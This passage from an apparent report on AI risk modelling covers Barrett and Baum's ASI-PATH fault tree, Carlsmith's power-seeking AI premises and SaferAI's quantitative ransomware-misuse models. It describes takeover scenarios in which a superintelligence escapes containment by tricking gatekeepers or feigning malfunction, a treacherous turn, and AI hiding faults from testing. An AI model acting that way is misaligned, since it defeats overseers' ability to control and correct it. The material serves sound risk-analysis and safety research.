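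The result also excludes anything missing from the plant model. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and high winds in 2020. Most still did not include internal fires or floods in 2024, nearly half a century after the Browns Ferry fire. Analysts have to judge those risks separately, using the plant owners' studies where they can.

### The car that would not start

Lewis and colleagues thought that no fault tree could be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts instead needed to show they had omitted only small contributions. The group disagreed about whether Rasmussen's team had shown this. Some members thought unknown accident sequences could at most multiply the risk by a small factor. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a reactor.

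Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. They gave participants a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how many out of every 100 failures each branch would cause. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed, so the causes in those branches now belonged under "all other problems". These were the average answers, in percent:

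| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | removed |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | removed |
| Vandalism | 5 | removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| *All other problems, if consistent with the full tree* | | *47* | *61* |

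In the first pruned tree, the last branch should have risen from 8 to 47 percent to take in the missing causes, but it rose only to 14. In the second, it should have risen to 61 percent but reached only 23. Participants gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Asking people to think about what the tree had left out helped only partly, and experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to the omissions. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they split it into two branches.

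Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found a similar bias among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. The usual explanation is that causes come to mind less easily when they aren't listed. Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, offered another explanation. Someone who sees no battery branch may reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. On this account, vague categories cause part of the apparent error, and clearer definitions would reduce it.

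Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained such results with a general theory, *Support Theory*, in which people judge an event as more probable when its component causes are spelled out. Listing more causes can therefore correct for neglected branches, but it can also inflate the probability of the branches an analyst finds most interesting. Separate teams could draw their trees independently, which would at least show how much the list of causes depends on who makes it. Analysts could also check what share of real precursors followed paths missing from earlier trees, and use that share to set the probability of the "other" branch.

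The size of the error depends on where the missing branch belongs. If a tree omits half of the ordinary causes, its total is too low by a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the launch models. Omitting a common cause can produce a much larger error. In the earlier example, a factory defect made the joint failure of three relief valves about a thousand times more likely.

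## Two early decompositions of AI catastrophe: the 2017 fault tree and Carlsmith's six premises

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, two of the three researchers who built the 2013 launch model, also published a fault tree for AI catastrophe in 2017. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split a similar catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability. Both analyses described AI systems that were hypothetical at the time. As of late 2026, some of the conditions they listed have been at least partly met.

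### Six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The tree's top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, that an ASI causes after taking control of the world. The scenario begins when people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI produces a more intelligent successor, which does the same. This "takeoff" ends in an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to dominate the world completely.

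An AND gate joins six conditions:

1. Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the ASI gains its decisive advantage.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

In their model, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Their top event therefore comes later than loss of control as defined here. An AI that nobody could stop, but whose goals happened to be harmless, would not cause it.

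Below condition 2, an OR gate joins two main kinds of seed AI and a catch-all for others. The first is a new design, such as an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, or a specialist that is good at AI research but below human level at most other things. The second is an emulation of a whole human brain. That branch needs an AND gate because the builders must scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model.

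Condition 3 has two layers of defence. The first is a set of limits on takeoff, which may fail in a fast ("hard") takeoff or a gradual ("soft") one. The second is containment of the finished superintelligence, which fails if the developers never attempt it or if the superintelligence escapes, for example by tricking its gatekeepers or pretending to malfunction. Barrett and Baum first write that containment as a whole fails if either layer fails, then that it fails only if both do. Only the second version fits their definitions, because if the limits on takeoff hold, there is no superintelligence to contain.

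Condition 4 has the most detail. People might try to make the AI's goals safe by proving mathematically, before launch, that they will stay safe, by training the AI toward good goals with rewards and punishments during a soft takeoff, or by some other approach. Each approach can fail for five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so the branch has thirty events at the bottom.

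Barrett and Baum attach five interventions to particular events in the tree. Review boards could stop risky projects or insist on containment. Encouraging safety research could make all thirty goal failures less likely. Enhancing human abilities, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces, could help people keep up with a soft takeoff, though not a hard one. Confining the AI, or having other AIs police it, could make escape harder. Each intervention has a separate link to each event it affects because it may affect some events more than others. A review board, for instance, might find it easier to stop a large dedicated project than an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

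### Why the authors assigned no probabilities

Barrett and Baum left every event as either true or false. They considered many parameters highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take far more research than would fit in one paper. They still expected the tree to help people see what could happen, which early signs to watch for, and where to intervene.

Barrett and Baum did not know which logic gate belonged in one part of the tree, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". The gate appears in a second diagram for condition 4, which lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before takeoff, including safe goals, stable goals, and openness to later training. If any one measure would be enough, all four must fail before the AI becomes unsafe, so the gate is AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe, so the gate is OR. If each measure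 fails independently with probability 0.3, the AND gate gives 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Better estimates of the four inputs would do little to close that gap. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability, but weighting the two equally gives 38 percent here, which is far from both results.

Barrett and Baum could have filled the gaps with uniform priors, as the 2013 launch model did for its least known steps. But in a companion chapter in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management* (2017), they warn that such priors are sensitive to the structure of the model. The chapter has a simpler tree with four conditions at its top gate: an ASI is physically possible, somebody builds one, it gains a decisive advantage, and it acts unsafely. If the conditions are independent and each has a mean probability of one half, this tree gives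 1/16, or 6 percent. Under the same assumptions, the six-condition tree gives 1/64, or 1.6 percent, solely because it has two more conditions.

The chapter also describes the risk as a race, in which safety measures must arrive before the ASI does. An analyst would therefore need to forecast each arrival time separately. Barrett and Baum recommend asking AI experts which steps matter and asking specialists in technological forecasting for the numbers.

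### Two opposed experts as inputs

Later in 2017, Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put numbers on half of the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They inferred the probabilities themselves from each side's arguments in a published dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then chose how much weight to give each side.

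The dispute covers three of the six conditions. On containment, Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks sustained deception is difficult, and that an AI would reveal its bad goals before it learned to hide them. On human efforts to make goals safe, Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to give to a machine, while Goertzel thinks they are only somewhat harder for it to learn than most things. On the AI's own efforts, Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, while Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values.

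| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.25 (weighted) |

Baum and colleagues gave the other three conditions probability 1, assuming that somebody builds a seed AI, that takeoff can happen and that deterrence fails. They did not justify this, and thought the true probability of a seed AI was much lower than 1. They also warned that their estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be mistaken.

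The way they combined the experts' views rests on a further unstated assumption. With equal weights, averaging the two estimates for each condition and then multiplying gives 0.26, while averaging the two men's totals gives 0.31. The first method treats the three disputes as unrelated, so whether Bostrom is right about one has no bearing on whether he is right about the others. The second assumes that one man is right about everything. The difference is small here, but it would grow with a longer chain of conditions or more extreme views.

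The exercise was more useful for examining a decision. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also keep the AI from learning human values by limiting its contact with people. If confinement lowers the probability of containment failing from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises the probability of the AI not learning human values from 0.4 to 0.7, the product goes from 0.20 to 0.21, so confinement does not reduce the risk. The tree shows that Bostrom, who favoured isolating the project, and Goertzel, who favoured opening it up, were emphasising different factors in the same product.

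### The tree in late 2026

Recent events have most changed the outlook for the condition that Baum and colleagues thought least certain. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. This is the start of a process in which AI improves AI, but people still direct it and it has not produced a superintelligence. Whether takeoff can go that far is still open. Events have also weakened a 2012 argument that people might never create human-level AI, which Barrett and Baum cited as a reason to doubt condition 1.

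Several branches look dated for other reasons. Brain emulation has played no part in recent progress. Companies released their models without mathematical proofs that the models' goals were safe. They rely on training with feedback, which is closer to the tree's second approach, although they use it on systems that are not in the middle of a takeoff. They also gave their models internet access and very many users, so the confinement the tree describes is not standard practice. Baum and colleagues favoured Goertzel on containment partly because the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. That reason is now much weaker, although an AI might still give itself away before it became skilled enough at lying. Conditions 3 to 6 concern an ASI, so events have not tested them directly.

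### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith's argument does not require a sudden takeoff or a single dominant AI.

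The concern is that power is useful for almost any objective, so an APS system with a faulty objective may seek it in ways nobody intended. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the premises before it are true:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
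4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5 percent by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. He held the numbers loosely from the start. With pessimistic or optimistic inputs, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

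The middle premises get moderate probabilities because Carlsmith expects people to notice trouble and respond. Ordinary testing should reveal many faults before deployment, unless a system deliberately hides them. Smaller accidents should prompt recalls, regulation or even international bans, as nuclear accidents did for nuclear power. These corrections could fail if capabilities grow too fast, or if cautious developers lose business to reckless ones. The damage in premise 4 equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which Carlsmith considers very far short of the permanent defeat of humanity.

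### From one in five million to three in four

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their probabilities, and twelve agreed to make them public. Their totals run from 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions. Carlsmith published their results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares the superforecasters' estimates, in percent, with those of three reviewers, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad.

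| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65 | 80 | 77 | 10 | 75 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40 | 58 | 75 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65 | 25 | 90 | 95 | 30 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40 | 5 | 95 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 | 40 | 98 | – | 98 |
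| Overall estimate | 5 | 1 | 65 | 2 | 0.00002 |

Wallace and the superforecasters reached totals within a percentage point of each other for very different reasons. Wallace doubted that the technology would arrive by 2070, whereas the superforecasters expected it to arrive but thought people would keep it under control. The final premise differs from the others because it is about how bad an AI takeover would be. Carlsmith thinks that is largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record matters less.

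By late 2026 it is hard to assign a low probability to the first two premises. AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Premise 1 also requires strategic awareness, which is harder to establish from outside, so it can still be disputed. The leading companies are competing to build general-purpose agents, which weakens Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2, that companies might get by with narrow, specialised tools. Premise 3 remains in dispute, and premises 4 to 6 are still forecasts, because no AI has caused anything like $1 trillion of damage by seeking power.

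If the first two premises are certain and the others keep their original values, Carlsmith's estimate becomes

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099,

or about 10 percent. Wallace's goes from 2 percent to 21 percent, because nearly all of the optimism was about timing. Thorstad's stays well below one in 100,000. These are not predictions of what the three would say today. The 40 percent for premise 3 allowed for up to fifty years of progress on alignment, and early arrival removes most of that time. On the other hand, experience with real systems may have made some people more confident that they can control them.

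### The multiple-stage objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer who gave the highest overall probability, thought Carlsmith's method made his estimate too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between them.

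The objection goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) explains that Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone first thought, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be well above half. After Trump had passed four stages, prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of the nomination, whereas a 50 percent chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25 percent.

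Small errors in each factor compound quickly. Six factors of 0.6 multiply to 0.047, while six factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.26, more than five times as much. Few people could defend a choice between 0.6 and 0.8 for any one premise about future AI. Carlsmith's six probabilities have the same product as six factors of 0.61. If the right probabilities had the same product as six factors of 0.8, the answer would have been about 26 percent.

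Factors can easily come out too low when one hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose that AI is either hard to control or easy to control, with even odds. Three things must go wrong, and each has a probability of 0.9 if control is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. Taken separately, each has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.125. The true figure is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365,

almost three times higher. The correct conditional probabilities are 0.5 for the first failure, 0.82 for the second and 0.89 for the third, because each failure is evidence that control is hard. An analyst who does not picture how the earlier failures would change the outlook will put the last two much too low. This is common-cause failure again, with the steps of an argument in place of relief valves.

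### How much the objection explains

If the conditional probabilities are right, multiplying them gives the right answer however many steps there are, and splitting one step into two doesn't change the product. Carlsmith had listed the possible biases in his report, and he pointed out that a short argument has the opposite danger, because it can hide how many things must go wrong. Some say people also make the reverse error of not multiplying at all along a chain of independent events.

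As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65 percent to the premise about the technology, 35 percent to alignment being much harder, and 20 percent to catastrophe following from that. The product is 4.6 percent, almost the same as his first answer. If the number of steps had determined the result, the shorter version should have been higher. The test is weak, though, because he already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent with it, as he more or less admits.

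Soares's own numbers are a slightly better test. With three premises, he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent. When he quickly estimated all six, the total was 69 percent, even though he was on guard against the error. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but he gave a total of 65 percent. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, while their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent. The superforecaster comparison is the least reliable, because the median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians. Kokotajlo's higher total may also include catastrophes that do not pass through all six premises.

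These gaps are all in the direction Soares predicted, and they range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of five. They are large enough to matter to anyone who would act differently at 5 percent than at 15. But they are far too small to explain the disagreement among the reviewers, whose highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of nearly four million. They also explain little of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, who reach 77 percent and about 5 percent on the same three premises. Most of that gap comes from the last two premises, where Soares expects alignment to be hard and institutions to respond badly.

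In replying to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as a forecast that someone will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. The analyst has to work out how many steps a claim really has and, if a hidden cause links several of them, make that cause its own premise. He doubted that the ease of alignment, the date of AI's arrival and the quality of society's response were closely related. But he conceded that a world that has already suffered $1 trillion of damage from AI may be more likely to go on to full disempowerment than he had estimated, and he was considering raising premise 5. An increase from 40 to 70 percent would bring the original total to 9 percent.

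### Routes outside the chain

An estimate based on a chain of premises can also be too low because it leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for this reason. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. An AI that lacks one of the three APS properties might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he told Soares that he did not think they made up close to half of the risk. He also excluded catastrophes that do not involve AI seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

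Soares argued that survival is the outcome with many requirements, so an account of survival should also be a chain of conditions. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare (50 percent), a fairly easy alignment problem (75 percent) and a research culture that takes the problem seriously (60 percent), which gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith had also written versions of his own argument in terms of survival, but in those any one favourable event is enough. They therefore restate his original calculation and could only give a 95 percent chance of survival.

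Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three requirements. If s is the chance of survival when at least one of them is missing, the total is

0.225 + 0.775 × s.

The probability of survival is 22.5 percent if s is zero and 61 percent if s is one half. It reaches Carlsmith's 95 percent only if s is about 0.94. The dispute is therefore mainly about s, the chance that the world survives when something important goes wrong, and neither way of writing the argument determines its value.

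Listing many alternative routes has its own bias, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Six independent routes to catastrophe with a 10 percent chance each give a total of 47 percent, and with 1 percent each they give 6 percent. Someone reluctant to give any route less than a few percent can reach an alarming total just by thinking of more routes. In the pruned-tree experiment, too, people judged a cause more important when it had two branches instead of one. Overlap adds to the problem, because routes that depend on the same failure of oversight, for example, are not independent.

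### Gates without numbers, numbers without gates

At the top level, ASI-PATH covers fewer ways for things to go wrong than Carlsmith's argument does, even though it has dozens of lower events and many "other" branches, while Carlsmith's argument has six steps in a row and no OR gate. Every path in ASI-PATH includes recursive self-improvement and world domination by an ASI, and the "other" branches only add variety within those limits. Barrett and Baum's simpler tree allows people to build a superintelligence directly, but it still requires one. Carlsmith's premises are broad enough to include a gradual loss of power to many systems, none of which is a superintelligence. How much a model covers depends on how broadly the analyst defines each event as well as on the number of OR gates.

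The tree is better for planning, because it shows where a review board or a confinement rule would act and what else would still have to fail. It cannot show which of two measures would help more, and the confinement example needed invented numbers even to show a trade-off. Carlsmith's probabilities let people locate disagreements and update part of the estimate when the technology arrived early, but they are still judgements. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic risk from AI, and that experts often rely on their best guesses. Neither analysis has data comparable to the false-alarm counts in the launch models, or even a list of existing safeguards whose failures someone could record.

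## The 2025 models of AI-assisted cyberattack and what loss of control lacks by comparison

Cyberattacks are much better documented than AI catastrophes because they happen constantly, some leave records, and security specialists share a catalogue of the steps attackers take. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a general method for quantifying risks from AI, along with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. The models cover people misusing AI rather than loss of control, but SaferAI meant the method to work for both.

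### Six steps from a scenario to a distribution

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the frequency of attempts, multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the harm from each success. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack.
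2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attempt must get through, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate all these numbers for a world without AI, mainly from past data.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
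6. Fit a probability distribution to each estimate, then draw from the distributions many times to get a distribution for the total.

The second step works much like a fault tree, but the team adds a "CHOICE" gate for alternatives that rule each other out. A thief might send stolen files through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry them out on a USB stick, but trying one could expose the other. If each has a 50 percent chance of working, an OR gate gives 75 percent and a CHOICE gate gives 50.

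Largely the same team applied the method in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Its first author is Malcolm Murray, but other papers cite it under the name of a co-author, Steve Barrett. Steve Barrett is a different person from Anthony Barrett, who worked on the 2013 launch model and ASI-PATH. Murray and colleagues do thank Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett's co-author on both, among their advisers and reviewers.

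### A ransomware attack in numbers

One of the nine models concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group breaks in through a known flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts its files, and demands a ransom to unlock the files and keep the data private. The group, called an "affiliate", rents its ransomware from a larger criminal operator.

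Murray and colleagues assume there are 700 affiliates worldwide. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40 percent of those attack companies of this kind, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40. Some of these shares are very uncertain. In the sources they consulted, estimates of the proportion of ransomware attacks that involve data theft range from 30 to 96 percent, and using the highest figure would more than double the number of groups.

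For the steps of the attack, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts the observed behaviour of attackers into 14 "tactics". They keep 11. They drop evading the company's defences, for example, because a failure to evade them already shows up as a failure at some other step. These are their estimates without AI, in percent:

| Step | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
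|---|---|---|
| Find a target and obtain tools | 100 | – |
| Break in | 60 | 25 to 90 |
| Run malicious code | 50 | 20 to 90 |
| Gain administrator rights | 70 | 25 to 90 |
| Explore the network | 85 | 70 to 95 |
| Spread to other machines | 65 | 50 to 80 |
| Gather valuable data | 90 | 75 to 95 |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90 | 80 to 100 |
| Send the data out | 85 | 70 to 90 |
| Encrypt the files | 80 | 60 to 90 |
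| Receive a ransom | 30 | 15 to 50 |

Multiplying the most likely probabilities for the steps through encryption gives an attempt a 6.4 percent chance of getting that far, and including the ransom payment lowers the product to 1.9 percent. If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 128 of the 2,000 attempts reach encryption and 38 end in a payment. At the scenario's assumed average ransom of $100,000, the groups collect $3.8 million a year. The harm exceeds the ransoms collected, because a company that refuses to pay may still lose its files and its customers' data.

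The figure of 200 attempts a year is less well supported than it looks. Murray and colleagues arrived at it by weighing three estimates: 150 from the hours of work an attack takes, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the assumption that a group needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. The last two assume that 10 percent of attempts succeed technically, but the paper's own table gives 6.4 percent. At that rate, a group would need about 630 attempts a year to get twelve ransoms, and would get fewer than four from 200 attempts.

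The figure based on past successes assumes three to four successful attacks per person per year, partly because the ransomware operator LockBit had about 13 victims per affiliate over four years. But the paper elsewhere defines an affiliate as a whole group rather than one person. If LockBit's affiliates were groups of ten, that evidence would support about 35 attempts per group, not 350. Readers can find such problems because the team published its reasoning line by line, which is an advantage over a single expert guess.

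### Adding AI to the model

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine agreed. The estimates used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each number in the model, the specialists considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. At each task, they assumed attackers had an AI able to solve everything up to that task, and gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. The work cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's summary post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

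Modest changes compound quickly in a model like this. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the number of groups from 10 to 15, the attempts per group from 200 to 300, the chance of breaking in from 60 to 75 percent, and the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 65 percent. None of these inputs doubles, but technically successful attacks rise from 128 to 467 a year.

The specialists expected the risk to rise steadily with the AI's ability, but were less certain how large it would be at higher levels. In the model, attackers without AI found it harder to gain administrator rights than to spread to other machines. (The most likely values in the table suggest the opposite, but the range for administrator rights extends down to 25 percent, which presumably lowers its average.) With the best AI of late 2025, spreading was harder, so a company expecting AI-assisted attackers might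 benefit more from dividing up its network.

The team had no human estimates of AI's effect for the other eight scenarios, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to simulate five kinds of cybersecurity expert. On the ransomware scenario, which had human estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

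AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, which were espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The reductions are at least partly an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Changing a skewed distribution in this way lowers its average even if nothing about the attack has changed. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

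### Whether to ask for the steps or the total

A critic commenting on SaferAI's post argued that describing the AI to experts and asking them directly how much damage to expect would be more accurate. Attacks might multiply once they became very profitable, or level off once companies had lost enough money to invest in defence. An expert estimating total damage can allow for both, while the formula treats attempts, success and damage as separate numbers and holds defences constant.

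SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting up a question gave better estimates. Experts also agree more readily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad sign, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with how the organisers combine the steps, and the method hides that disagreement. The team countered that experts asked for a total may each be imagining a different attack.

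This is close to the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares over the multiple-stage fallacy, but an experiment could help here because the same experts could answer both the direct and the detailed questions. SaferAI would like to run one and use the direct answers to check the detailed ones, but has lacked the time and money.

Checking either answer against reality is harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears in the yearly figures, the model needs review. This check would work only for very large effects. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the data are too incomplete to directly reveal gradual increases due to AI, since victims under-report attacks and definitions of cybercrime keep changing.

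### Networks of causes and bands of risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to model how causes depend on one another, with phishing as the case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The network includes both defences and attackers' abilities. It is meant to establish whether a threat has crossed a level of risk at which a regulator or company should act, for example by pausing a release.

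Such a network can include a hidden cause directly, like the difficulty of controlling AI in the objection to Carlsmith's method. For example, if an attacker's skill at evading security software affects both running malicious code and sending data out, success at the first raises the estimated chance of success at the second.

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks too, but simplified ones that cannot calculate how success at any one step changes the chance of success at any other. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the previous one succeeded. This is enough if success at one step means all the earlier ones succeeded, but Murray and colleagues point out that attackers do not always follow the listed order.

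The fuller network takes more work to build because each added yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities an event needs. An event with three causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (April 2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues assess risk by going systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect, not by selecting scenarios. They consider harm from incompetence as well as competence, and trace each path both forward from the system and backward from the harm. They then rate the severity and likelihood of each harm in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and document the assumptions behind each rating.

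Probability bands avoid false precision, but they widen when multiplied. If a harm requires three events, each with a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may be enough to separate a negligible risk from an intolerable one, but it doesn't help in choosing between two safeguards when one is twice as effective as the other. The systematic search should miss fewer hazards than a choice of nine scenarios, though Murray and colleagues think it may produce an overwhelming number of hazards.

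### Doubts from a workshop of 22 experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto helped write it, so many of its criticisms come from people who built the methods.

The report calls the assumption that a model's parameters are independent "rarely justified", because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the ransomware model, the technical success rate is 0.1 percent when every step up to encryption is set to the bottom of its range, and 43 percent when every step is set to the top. Independent draws almost never come near either extreme. If one factor, such as an unexpectedly capable AI, moved all the steps together, results near the extremes would be much more common. SaferAI partly allows for this by taking all the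 numbers in each draw from the same expert, so that an expert's general optimism or pessimism affects the whole draw.

This is mainly a gap in the data, since the mathematics for dependent events already exists. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45. Experts who struggle to estimate the parameters would also have to estimate these relationships, and poor estimates could make the model worse.

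More data on known attacks cannot close the coverage gap, because it doesn't show how many unknown attacks remain. Participants concluded that many current models effectively give lower bounds on risk. SaferAI's gates could include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, like the "all other problems" branch in the car experiment, but the team sets it to zero for simplicity, which lowers the estimate further. Murray and colleagues also expect to underestimate total harm where rare, enormous losses make up much of it.

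A lower bound can still help people choose between safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release. The total may not even be a true lower bound, because overestimates for the included scenarios could outweigh the risk from the omitted ones. The ransomware model shows how easily one input could be several times too large.

Participants saw some value in running several models with different structures. If the models produce different damage estimates but the same safeguard ranks first in each, a decision maker can have more confidence in the ranking. The models could still share an unnoticed flaw, particularly if the same few experts supply the numbers.

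### Why loss of control is harder

Murray and colleagues expected their method to extend to loss of control, which also has an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm, but they had not tested it there. SaferAI's post announced plans to do so. In the discussion below the post, however, a team member agreed that loss of control is very different from nuclear safety and said the team was now taking "a very different approach" to it, more qualitative than the cyber models.

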